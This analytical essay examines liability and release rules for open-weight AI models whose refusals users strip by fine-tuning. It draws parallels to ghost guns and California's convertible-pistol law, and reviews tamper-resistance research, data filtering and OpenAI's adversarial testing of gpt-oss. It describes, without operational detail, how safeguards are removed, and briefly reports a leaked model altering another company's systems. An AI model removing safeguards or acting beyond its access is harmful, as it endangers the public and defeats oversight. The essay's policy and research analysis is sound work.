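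Court cases about open-weight models have mainly concerned copyright. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled for Meta in a suit by authors whose books Meta had used to train Llama. That November the English High Court held that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the weights do not store the photographs.

A lawsuit that San Francisco filed in August 2024 comes closer to the problem of modified models. The city sued the operators of websites that turn photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. It said that such sites rely on adapted versions of open-source image models, but it did not sue the developers of those models. One operator settled in 2025 for $100,000 and agreed to stop. Like the cities that sued over guns, San Francisco chose defendants with websites and paying customers.

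### California's vetoed bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made some developers responsible for other people's modifications of their models. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to keep the model and its "derivatives" from causing or enabling a critical harm, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have let the state's attorney general sue for penalties, but not victims.

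Under the bill, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative of the original developer's model unless the modifier used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million, in which case the modifier became the developer of a new model. The fine-tuning job described earlier used 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, about seven million times fewer than the threshold, so the original developer would have stayed responsible after practically every safeguard removal. The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down, but it limited this duty to the copies they controlled.

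Supporters thought the treatment of derivatives was the point of the bill, because a developer could otherwise meet its duties with safeguards that anyone could remove. Critics replied that nobody can foresee what strangers will do with a model's weights, and that careful companies would stop publishing them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He gave a different reason, that regulating only the largest models might give the public false confidence while smaller ones proved just as dangerous. The bill would have missed many models, such as gpt-oss-120b, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with about a twentieth of the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

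### Europe's new rules and the American bills

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly defines software, including AI, as a product. It will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers injury, property damage or loss of personal data can then claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer.

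The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who gives away a modified model is probably not liable under it. If a company builds that model into a product it sells, the company, not the hobbyist, is liable for a defect in the model. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large developer that publishes weights for free but profits from them in other ways. Supply generally counts as commercial when the developer charges for the software or takes users' personal data in return. Some open-weight licences also restrict use so heavily that the software may not qualify as open source.

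In the United States, Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) notes that people still disagree about whether liability standards should apply to AI at all. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over unsafe designs. Under the bill, a business that substantially modifies a system before using it could be liable as if it were the developer. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided the developers publish enough about how the models work.

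Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI acted on its own. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else caused it, and those are the arguments that matter most for modified models.

### A worked case

Suppose an American company publishes an open-weight model that refuses to help with hacking. An anonymous user removes the refusals and uploads the modified model to a hosting site under a name that advertises ransomware. A man in Ohio downloads it and uses it to lock a hospital's records. A nurse who can't see a patient's chart gives the patient the wrong dose, and the resulting injuries cost the patient $2 million.

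The patient would win against the attacker, but the attacker is in prison and has no money. He would also have a good claim against the modifier, who gave the upload a name that promoted the crime. To identify the modifier, he would ask a court to order the host to hand over the account's email and IP addresses, but these may not show who it is. Section 230 would probably protect the host from liability.

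The remaining defendant is the developer, whose lawyers would argue that two people made deliberate choices after the release and that five other models would have worked just as well for the attacker. The attacker might also have succeeded with the unmodified model, since refusals barely slowed AISI's testers. That would weaken the claim that poor tamper resistance caused the injury, though it would help a patient who argued that the developer should never have released the model. Most judges would probably dismiss the case or rule for the developer before trial.

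If such a case did reach a jury, the amount the developer owed would depend largely on how the state divides damages. Suppose the jury awarded $2 million and assigned 75 percent of the responsibility to the attacker, 20 percent to the modifier and 5 percent to the developer. The developer would owe $100,000 if state law limits each defendant to its own share. If the law makes every defendant responsible for the whole amount, the developer could owe the full $2 million, because nobody can collect from the attacker or the modifier.

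SB 1047 would not have helped the patient even if Newsom had signed it, because the harm was far below $500 million and only the state could sue. Under the European directive, a patient in Lyon would have to show that the model was defective when the developer released it, but not that the developer was careless. The developer would argue that its safeguards worked until somebody removed them. The patient would reply that safeguards this easy to remove were the defect, and no court has ruled on that question.

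### Who would end up paying

Critics of developer liability object that it would fall on easily identified companies, while the anonymous people who remove the safeguards would pay nothing. This is largely right if each defendant is liable for the full damages. Such a rule would also be easier to enforce against American developers than Chinese ones. If Meta stopped publishing weights for fear of lawsuits and Alibaba continued, people would have no fewer models to modify.

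Defenders of liability reply that only the developer can make a model harder to alter before millions of copies exist. They add that negligence law requires only reasonable care, so a developer that tested its safeguards and filtered its data would have a defence. The AI LEAD Act would make it easier to sue foreign developers by requiring them to name an American agent who can receive a lawsuit, though a judgment would still be hard to collect from a company with no assets in the country.

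Modifiers are also easier to reach than the objection assumes. Sokhansanj found that a few accounts supply most downloads. Some of the people behind them are publicly known, and applications built on these models have operators who take payments. The gun-kit lawsuits worked by targeting suppliers like these for their own sales and advertising. To get the same result for AI, a legislature would first have to make some of that conduct unlawful, such as supplying a model that somebody has altered and advertised for crime. Lawsuits could then reach the busiest suppliers without making a developer liable for everything that strangers do with its weights.

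## Duties on whoever releases the base product

Lawsuits usually follow an injury, but a legislature can act earlier by requiring the original maker to change a product before selling it. California did this in 2025 with pistols that people convert into machine guns. Like an open-weight model, such a pistol is a finished product that somebody else alters.

### California's law on convertible pistols

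A conversion device fits on the back of a pistol and keeps it firing while the shooter holds the trigger. Federal and California law already banned both the devices and the converted guns, but their use grew. ATF found that the number of devices police recovered in crimes rose 784 percent between 2019 and 2023. Smoking Gun's *Facing Pressure, Glock Is Set to Phase Out Current Pistols* (2025) gives the 2023 count as 5,816, which implies roughly 660 in 2019. CBS News reports that ATF gave the devices their own category only in 2023, so better record-keeping may explain part of the rise. But Everytown (2025) found a seven-fold increase since 2020 in the 17 cities that could supply five years of figures.

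California's AB 1127 regulates the pistol as well as the conversion device. Since 1 July 2026, licensed dealers there may not sell a "machinegun-convertible pistol". The California Department of Justice's *New and Amended Firearms/Weapons Laws* (2026) defines this as a semi-automatic pistol that has a cross-shaped trigger bar and that a user can readily convert into a machine gun by hand or with household tools. A dealer pays up to $1,000 for a first violation and loses their licence after a third. The law also requires gun companies to use reasonable controls to prevent people from fitting conversion devices.

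This law is much clearer than ATF's "readily" test because a pistol without the trigger bar falls outside the ban, so a manufacturer knows what to change. The drafters also anticipated a token fix. A California Senate analysis shows that the June 2025 draft would still have covered a pistol with a piece of plastic moulded into the frame to block the device.

According to the same analysis, dealers would have to stop selling all 54 Glock models on the state's list of approved handguns. This raised the question of whether banning most of one company's products was a sufficiently narrow response to crimes committed by people who alter them. Gun Owners of California, a lobby group, argued that lawful buyers would lose a popular gun while criminals continued to break the law, and that nearly any semi-automatic pistol could in theory count as convertible. The Brady Campaign, which supported the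 bill, replied that Glock had known about the problem for years and had not fixed it.

### Glock's redesign and the court cases

Within two weeks of Governor Newsom signing AB 1127 in October 2025, a distributor told dealers that Glock would stop shipping most of its existing pistols on 30 November and replace them with a new "V Series", with internal changes to the slide and trigger. Dealers and gun journalists concluded that the changes were meant to block conversion devices, though Glock did not say so. The bill was not the only pressure on Glock, because Chicago, New Jersey, Minnesota and several other governments were already suing the company over the same design.

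The redesign may not have blocked conversion devices for long. *Glock's New V-Series Just Hit a Major Problem*, a post on a gun-owners' site, describes reports that people had already made devices to fit the new pistols. Even if those reports are right, a new device would have to spread before it did as much damage as the old one. Millions of older Glocks also remain in circulation, and AB 1127 lets Californians buy them from each other through a dealer.

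The National Rifle Association and other gun-rights groups challenged the law in court soon after it was signed (America's 1st Freedom, *Glock Retools*, 2025). The US Justice Department filed its own suit on 1 July 2026, the day the sales ban began (Zimmermann, *DOJ launches lawsuit over California's Glock ban after warning*, 2026). A federal judge, Monica Ramirez Almadani, refused to suspend the law. She said the Second Amendment claim might have merit, but the department had based its suit on a law about police misconduct that might not fit (Edwards, *California Glock Ban Won't Be Halted After Judge Denies DOJ Motion*, 2026). She also saw no irreparable harm, because people could still buy dealers' old stock or a used pistol. The department then asked for an injunction (Knighton, *DOJ Files for Injunction Against California's Glock Ban*, 2026). It is unclear whether the court has ruled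 on that request.

Connecticut passed a similar law in 2026 (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Prohibiting the Sale and Importation of Pistols*, 2026). On 30 September, federal judge Kari Dooley blocked it. *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho* (Hutchison, 2026) quotes her objection that the state could not explain why a pistol made that day needed no regulation but the same pistol made a day later did. Maryland's version remains in force after a court ruling there (CBS News, *Maryland's attorney general praises court ruling keeping state's "Glock ban" in effect*).

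An exemption for existing stock helped California's law but hurt Connecticut's. A rule on new AI models would need the same exemption, because nobody can recall models that have already been released. The Second Amendment would not apply to it, but a judge hearing a free-speech challenge could ask a question much like Dooley's.

A bigger obstacle to copying AB 1127 for AI is that researchers are still looking for a safer design for open-weight models. With pistols, lawmakers knew that a safer design existed and that Glock could adopt one, because most pistols never had the vulnerable trigger bar.

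### Training a model to resist changes

When a developer teaches a finished model to refuse harmful requests, the model keeps its dangerous knowledge. Researchers quoted by O'Brien and colleagues describe this kind of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over abilities that barely change. More training can remove the wrapper quickly because the model has nothing new to learn.

Several teams have tried to make the change go deeper. Circuit breaking trains the model so that a request on a dangerous subject scrambles its internal activity, which stops it from giving a useful answer. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activity to push it towards harmful answers, then trains it to behave well anyway. A third method, TAR, simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training so that the model learns to withstand it.

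None of these has held up well. Researchers measure resistance in steps, each one small update to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues cite many tests in which existing methods failed within several hundred steps, and often far fewer. Two teams that retested TAR found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison, partly because it was expensive and delicate to run.

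Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so the realistic aim is to make removing them laborious. A safeguard that took a specialist a month to remove would still stop most of the people who now use a free tool to do it, at least until somebody uploaded a copy of the model with the safeguard already removed.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

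Removing a model's safeguards can't expose knowledge the model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered data and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others.

The filter first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. A small AI classifier then selected which flagged documents to discard. Most documents never reached the classifier, so filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42 percent of documents in the main phase of training.

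The filtered models scored much lower on a multiple-choice test of knowledge used as a proxy for biological danger, and the researchers saw no loss in other abilities. When the researchers tried to teach the models the missing material, the models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training could withstand.

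That is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the text originally used to train the models, so the computing would be cheap. The hard part of the attack is finding a couple of thousand books' worth of specialist text, which should deter a hobbyist more than a state laboratory.

The study has other limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied it with documents. The models were also small and fairly weak by design. Casper and colleagues, several of whom worked on the study, say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, would need much heavier filtering.

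Later results are mixed. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the training data of its open-weight gpt-oss models and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. The two scored about the same on biology. This may show only that OpenAI removed too little, since about half of the material in those datasets remained.

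*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses the *Deep Ignorance* models to show a more basic problem. Two versions of the strictly filtered model differed only in the internal arrangement of their weights, so they gave the same answers before retraining. After identical retraining, one scored 8.7 percentage points higher than the other on questions neither had seen. A regulator therefore can't rely on a model's answers, or on a developer's promise that it removed the data, to tell how well the model will resist retraining.

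*DETER* (2026) filters the training text and also suppresses unwanted abilities during the initial training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies filtering in models trained on proteins instead of prose.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues find that its effects last when developers filter out a whole scientific or technical field, but not when they target a narrow topic or a general habit such as rudeness. Hacking is an especially awkward case because defenders of computer systems learn from much the same material as attackers. A law that required filtering might therefore reduce the biological risk of open-weight models but do little about the hacking risk, which is currently better documented.

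### Testing a deliberately modified version first

A developer who cannot prevent users from modifying a model can at least test what the modifications would lead to. Before August 2025, companies releasing open-weight models mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI pointed out that this measure is of little use when users can remove the refusals, so they modified gpt-oss-120b themselves before its release.

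They imagined an attacker with real expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not afford to build such a model from scratch. First they trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its other abilities. Then they trained it to be as good as possible at biology, using specialist data and a web browser. They trained another version on hacking competitions.

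The biology version improved a great deal but was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, then OpenAI's main closed reasoning model, on one of the company's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1. The hacking version also did worse than o3.

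OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed this work and concluded that even the modified model stayed below "High", the level at which OpenAI believes a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also judged that rival open-weight models already scored about as well on most of the tests, and it released the weights.

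The study's great strength is that it assumes the safeguards are gone, so a rule based on it would not have to define "readily". Its main weakness is that OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and stood to gain from the release. The researchers also left the rival models unmodified, so the comparison understated what those models could do and made gpt-oss look more dangerous beside them.

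The result is dated for a different reason. It compared gpt-oss with the models of August 2025, using the training methods OpenAI had then. Better tools could get more capability out of the same weights today.

### Four duties a law could impose

The lightest duty is disclosure, which would require a developer to publish what it filtered out of the training data, how it tested the model and what a modified version could do. This costs little and lets buyers and governments compare companies. Casper and colleagues complain that developers often don't report how much data they filtered, which is one reason nobody can say why filtering worked in *Deep Ignorance* and apparently failed in gpt-oss. But a disclosure duty alone wouldn't stop a developer from releasing the weights after reporting alarming results.

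A stronger law would require developers to test a deliberately modified version of the model. OpenAI assumed an attacker with millions of dollars, and a university or start-up could not afford to match that budget for every release. A government body such as AISI could run the tests instead, or the law could apply only to models above a certain level of ability, which would exempt most small models.

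Staged release gives testers more time. OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2 in February 2019 and the full model in November. A developer can also offer a model through its own servers for some months, watch for misuse, and publish the weights only if nothing serious turns up. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel build their proposal around this idea. They would make the degree of openness depend on demonstrated safety, with more capable models going to selected users under conditions. The main risk is that the weights leak, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. Closed access also doesn't show what people will do once they can change the weights.

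The strictest option is to forbid the release of a model that fails review. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that mandatory reviews have no force without such a ban. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a general ban on open models. A ban limited to models that fail is the AI rule closest to AB 1127, since the developer may sell or publish the product once it has fixed the fault. It is also the hardest option to get right, because a mistaken refusal keeps a useful model from everyone and a mistaken approval cannot be reversed.

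The law can combine all four. Developers of ordinary models could only have to disclose, while those near the frontier would test a modified version and release in stages. A ban would affect only the rare model that gave a modifier a severely harmful ability that people couldn't already download.

### What the law requires today

No major jurisdiction has a rule as strict as that, although Europe comes closest.

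| Rule | Open-weight releases it covers | Main duties | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models offered in the EU, with heavier duties for those presumed to carry systemic risk | Copyright policy and summary of training data; for systemic risk, also testing, risk reduction and incident reports | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report at release and incident reports; the largest companies also publish a safety framework | None |
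| New York RAISE Act | Much the same models, from January 2027 | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | None |
| US federal review | Apparently none | Voluntary safety review | No formal power |
| China's generative AI rules | Public services built on a model, more than the weights themselves | Security assessment, registration, content controls and labels | Officials can refuse to register a service |

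The EU AI Act exempts many open-weight developers from its documentation requirements if their licence lets anyone use, change and share the model freely. The exemption does not cover models that carry systemic risk. Their developers must test them, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. Developers that sign the code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, commit to safeguards that can withstand pressure such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they distribute the model. They also commit not to release a model unless they judge its systemic risk acceptable. Mistral was among the code's early supporters, while Meta refused to sign it in July 2025.

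Together, those duties come close to requiring signatories to test the modified version, though each signatory sets its own standard for acceptable risk. The Commission can fine companies for breaches, but its power to order a recall would be of limited use once people had downloaded the weights.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, treats publishing weights as a deployment, so it covers open releases as well as closed ones. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must say how it assesses catastrophic risk and summarise the results when it releases a new frontier model. The company does not have to test modified versions or meet any safety standard. SB 53's training-compute threshold, like that of SB 1047, excludes gpt-oss-120b.

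The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than SB 53. It would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the bill that December on condition of amendments that dropped this prohibition and brought the bill close to SB 53.

The federal government began its own review of powerful new models in 2026, though little about it is public. MacCarthy calls the review voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate could face export controls. He also reports that it apparently excludes open-weight models, whether American or Chinese. Publishing a model's weights may therefore bring its developer less federal scrutiny than keeping them private.

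China's 2023 rules apply to services that companies offer to the public there, whether the model is open or closed. Özcan and colleagues found that the rules focus mainly on content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less on testing for dangerous abilities. A company that only uploads weights for others to download appears to have few duties under these rules.

### The case for openness

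The benefit the two sides agree on most is research. Casper and colleagues, who want far better safeguards, credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Every defence described above also depended on open weights, because researchers had to attack a model to see whether its safeguards held.

Companies argue that restricting open models would harm competition. MacCarthy credits Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association with a successful campaign in 2026 against such restrictions, including those on Chinese models that many American start-ups use. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run models, so it gains when more people run them, but the argument may still be right. A start-up that builds on a closed model depends on a supplier that can raise the price, change the model or become a rival.

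Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also cited privacy in a 2024 open letter, writing that many organisations handle data they cannot send to another company's servers. Meta has since become less consistent about publishing weights. It released Muse Spark 1.1 as a closed model in July 2026 but plans to publish the weights of its successor.

The White House supports open models because it sees a national advantage in them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 argued that open models could become worldwide standards in business and research, and that they should be founded on American values. If American companies stopped releasing open models, developers elsewhere would build on Chinese ones instead, as many already do.

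There are few good estimates of what all this is worth. Özcan and colleagues cite a study's forecast that open-source software will add about 2.2 percent to national economies in the long run, but software that anyone can read and rebuild is quite different from a file of weights.

### The case for limits

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has compared releasing the weights of the largest models to selling nuclear weapons at a high-street electronics shop. The comparison is exaggerated, but it rests on a serious argument that the cost of training is the main thing keeping dangerous abilities out of most people's hands, and that a developer who publishes the weights removes that protection.

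Özcan and colleagues make a more moderate case based on irreversibility. They worry that one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another releases an equivalent one after hardly any testing. They also doubt that governments will notice in time when a release crosses a dangerous threshold.

MacCarthy argues that open and closed models should be treated equally. He notes that a testing contractor's mistake let Muse Spark 1.1 onto the internet during a security test, and that the model altered another company's systems. He sees no sense in reviewing that model while exempting its successor because Meta plans to publish the weights. He also rejects the claim that safeguards on open models are pointless because users can remove them, since people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning it, for instance. This reply is only partly convincing, because a closed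 model's developer can spot the attempt and cut the customer off. The test of a modified version therefore matters much more for open weights.

The two sides are closer than their slogans make them sound. Few of these advocates of limits want to end open release, and most of its benefits for research, privacy and competition come from models that would pass any reasonable test. The dispute is mainly about the few most capable models and who bears the burden of proof. Advocates of openness want evidence of harm before a government restricts a release, while advocates of limits want evidence of safety before a release that nobody can undo.

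### If other countries keep publishing

The strongest practical objection to any of these duties is that they would bind only some developers. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. The problem is milder for AB 1127 because a Glock, unlike model weights, can't be downloaded from another state.

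MacCarthy compares Peng's point to the slogan that if governments outlaw guns, only outlaws will have them. He replies that governments restrict guns anyway and public safety improves. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because a smuggled gun, unlike a model, can't be copied for free. His second, better reply is that most people get models from a few hosts and run the larger ones on rented servers from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. A ban would therefore keep most ordinary businesses away from a foreign model, even if copies survived.

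How much a national rule achieves depends on what is available elsewhere. Suppose an American developer wants to release a model that would give attackers a new ability in January, and the best foreign open-weight model will reach the same level in May. Blocking the release gives defenders four more months to fix their systems. But if a foreign developer had published an equally capable model in December, blocking the American one would gain nothing and would push lawful users towards the foreign model. The second situation is probably more common, because Chinese companies now publish the strongest open-weight models.

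A regulator could ask how much more dangerous a release is than the models people can already download, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But each developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, and ten such releases add up to a large increase that nobody had to justify. A fixed ceiling on dangerous capabilities would prevent this, but only if the main countries producing these models adopted it together.

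Governments have some influence over foreign developers who want access to their customers. The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in Europe, including by direct download, and requires foreign developers of systemic-risk models to appoint a representative there. MacCarthy wants the United States to set similar conditions for its own market and to use them in talks with China, which he thinks shares the US interest in preventing cyberattacks and biological weapons. Z.AI's work on a risk framework for open weights suggests that at least one Chinese developer accepts part of the argument. A company that earns nothing in Europe or America could still ignore both sets of rules, and a single upload of a dangerous model would be enough to release it.

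## What enforcement against home-made guns reduced

Since 2022, when the federal rule on kits took effect, police in California and several large cities have recovered fewer ghost guns. The national count had levelled off by 2023 but not fallen, and printed guns were becoming more common. It is hard to tell how much of this the law caused. Nobody knows how many ghost guns exist, and the figures cover only those that police found, recognised and reported.

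### The national count

ATF's count covers the suspected ghost guns that police recover and submit for tracing, including conversion devices.

| Year | All suspected ghost guns | Conversion devices | Total without the devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | – | – |
| 2018 | 2,648 | – | – |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
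| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

The total grew almost twelvefold between 2017 and 2021, then by 41 percent in 2022 and less than 1 percent in 2023. Without the conversion devices, it fell by about 11 percent in 2023. The 11 percent figure is rough because ATF's tables are inconsistent. The yearly counts add up to 8,740 conversion devices for 2022 and 2023, but the breakdown by type of weapon lists only 6,296 for both years, even with machine guns and their parts included.

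A few large seizures can also distort the figures for a small state. North Dakota's count rose from 17 in the five years to 2021 to 998 in the next two years, and nearly all of the 998 appear to have been conversion devices.

Ghost guns have been a small share of the crime guns that police trace, at 0.5 percent of ATF's total in 2017, 4.2 percent in 2021 and 5.3 percent in 2023. Their share of all crime guns is probably higher, because a trace cannot identify the buyer of an unmarked gun, so police have less reason to request one. ATF believes that police hold many more ghost guns than they have submitted for tracing.

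Part of the rise came from better record-keeping. ATF taught police how to identify ghost guns and asked them to report each one. It attributes the rise to both more guns and greater awareness, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

The national trend since 2023 is unclear. ATF published its general trace data for 2024 in the summer of 2026, about eight months late, and its 2025 data that autumn (Asher, 2026, *How New ATF Firearms Trace Data Helps Tell A Story*). But the 2024 California page of ATF's *Firearms Trace Data* sorts guns into categories such as pistols, rifles and conversion devices, with none for ghost guns. Any new national count may not be comparable with the old one, because ATF changed its reporting system in August 2024 to make ghost guns easier to record.

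### California's decline

California has the best data of any state, because its police must report every crime gun to the state's justice department. Campus Safety's *What Are Ghost Guns and Are They Being Used in School Shootings?* lists the department's figures. Police recovered 326 ghost guns in 2017, 1,572 in 2019 and 10,877 in 2021. The number then fell to 10,098 in 2022 and 8,340 in 2023.

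Ghost gun recoveries have continued to decline. The California Office of Gun Violence Prevention's *A Strategic Plan to Sustain California’s Record Progress Against Gun Violence* (2026) reports that they fell by 37 percent between 2021 and 2025, which implies about 6,850 recoveries in 2025. Recoveries of crime guns with serial numbers fell by only 2 percent. Ghost guns accounted for 76 percent of the total drop in crime guns recovered, although they were never more than about a fifth of the total. Their share fell from about 18 percent in 2021 to about 12 percent in 2025.

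Police still recover more than four times as many ghost guns as in 2019, so enforcement has reversed only part of the surge.

California's decline is hard to see in the national figures because the numbers in other states were rising. ATF reports that the rest of the country averaged 3,421 ghost guns a year from 2017 to 2021 and about 16,800 a year in 2022 and 2023, including most of the conversion devices. California's share of the national total fell from 55 to 39 percent. ATF also understates California's own growth between the two periods. It gives the state's 2017–21 average as 5,218 a year, apparently because it divided a five-year total by four. The correct average is 4,175, so the increase to the 2022–23 average was 153 percent, not 102 percent.

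### Other cities

Ten cities outside Los Angeles have comparable counts for 2022 and 2023, which The Trace collected from police departments and a court filing.

| City | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | 575 | 526 | −9% |
| Baltimore | 516 | 347 | −33% |
| Washington, D.C. | 500 | 407 | −19% |
| New York | 436 | 400 | −8% |
| Oakland | 354 | 305 | −14% |
| San Francisco | 224 | 195 | −13% |
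| Boston | 104 | 86 | −17% |
| Newark | 64 | 39 | −39% |
| Hartford | 58 | 37 | −36% |
| Pittsburgh | 54 | 21 | −61% |
| All ten | 2,885 | 2,363 | −18% |

The Trace reports a 25 percent decline in Baltimore, which does not match its own counts. If the percentage is right, the 2023 count should be about 387, and the combined decline would be 17 percent.

These cities are not a fair sample. Seven of the ten figures come from a brief in which 20 cities urged the Supreme Court to uphold the 2022 rule, and a city whose numbers were rising would have had little reason to include them. Several of the police departments that The Trace contacted did not track ghost guns.

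New York's later figures show an uneven decline. Kriegstein (2026) reports in *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* that police there had seized 304 ghost guns in 2024 by 10 August, well ahead of the pace of 2023. They seized only 293 in the whole of 2025. In 2026 they had seized 199 by 10 August, 18 percent more than by the same date in 2025. San Diego County recovered 207 ghost guns in 2022, 210 in 2023 and 129 in 2024, according to Times of San Diego (2025). The county's annual report describes 2023 as part of a downward trend, though the number rose slightly that year.

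The decline has not occurred in every city. In Chicago, police recovered two ghost guns in 2016 and 455 in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why law enforcement fears new ‘ghost gun’ bans won’t stop the surge* (2026), and recoveries appear to have stayed near 400 a year since. In September 2026, federal agents warned of a growing number of ghost guns around Atlanta, according to 95.5 WSB's *Federal agents warn of growing number of ghost guns in metro Atlanta* (2026). The Washington Examiner also describes a continuing national surge, but its figures for individual cities stop in 2021, before the federal rule took effect.

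### Did the law cause the decline?

California's figures allow a simple test. Suppose that ghost guns would have followed the same path as guns with serial numbers if nobody had acted against kits. They would have fallen by 2 percent from 10,877, to about 10,660. Police actually recovered about 6,850 in 2025, so the estimated effect is:

10,660 − 6,850 ≈ 3,800 fewer ghost guns in one year

The comparison helps because many other explanations should affect both kinds of gun. If police had made fewer arrests or stopped fewer cars, they would have found fewer guns of every kind. Falling violence should also have affected both kinds, since it was a national trend. ATF cites preliminary figures showing 17.5 percent fewer murders in 2024. But Asher points out that the number of guns police sent for tracing hardly fell in 2024 and 2025, so less violence does not necessarily mean many fewer recovered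 guns.

The assumption behind the test is weak, however. Between 2019 and 2021, recoveries of ghost guns in California rose by 589 percent, while recoveries of guns with serial numbers rose by 10 percent. Because the two had moved so differently before the law changed, they might well have moved differently afterwards even without it. If ghost guns would have kept spreading, the estimate of 3,800 is too low. The California Office of Gun Violence Prevention takes this view and suggests that police might have expected tens of thousands more ghost guns between 2023 and 2025. But a product's sales rarely double every year for long, and demand for ghost guns may have been close to its peak in 2021.

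The age of the guns also complicates the comparison. Almost every kit gun that police found in 2021 was fairly new, while a gun with a serial number may be decades old. Of the guns recovered in California in 2024 for which ATF could calculate an age, 71 percent had been sold at least three years earlier. Americans bought unusually many guns in 2020, and Asher finds that recently bought guns made up a larger share of traced guns from 2020 to 2022 than before or since. The end of a buying boom that affected all new guns could therefore explain part of the fall in ghost guns. It would be better to compare ghost guns only with serial-numbered guns sold within the previous two or three years.

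People who can't get a kit may also obtain an ordinary gun instead. Richard Marianos, a former senior ATF official, told the Washington Examiner that criminals still get guns mainly through theft, burglary and straw purchases (buying a gun for someone barred from having one). Each person who switches lowers California's count of home-made guns and raises its count of ordinary ones, so the test would exaggerate the benefit. But not everyone can have switched, because the state's total of crime guns fell by roughly 5,000.

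California's officials believe that police mistake some ghost guns for factory guns because the guns carry false serial numbers or imitate a known brand. As officers get better at spotting them, the recorded number should rise even if the real number stays the same, so training probably doesn't explain a recorded fall. Part of the fall may not be real if makers have become better at faking serial numbers, which nobody has measured. Changes in state law can affect the count too. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* notes that some of the earlier growth may reflect enforcement of the state's 2019 registration rule, not more ghost guns. That study had to estimate the number of ghost guns from entries with an unknown manufacturer because the records were so poor.

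Enforcement probably reduced the number of ghost guns reaching criminals in California, but the size of the effect is uncertain. It is even harder to tell which measure caused any reduction, because California's own restrictions began in June 2022 and the federal rule followed in August, while cities were already suing Polymer80.

Ghost gun recoveries fell in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh in 2023, although Pennsylvania is not among the 17 states that ATF listed in January 2025 as having laws on ghost guns. The drop also came before Philadelphia's settlement with Polymer80. This suggests that the federal rule reduced recoveries, though less violence or pressure from lawsuits elsewhere could also explain the drop. In Chicago, recoveries have barely changed even though Illinois has a ghost gun law.

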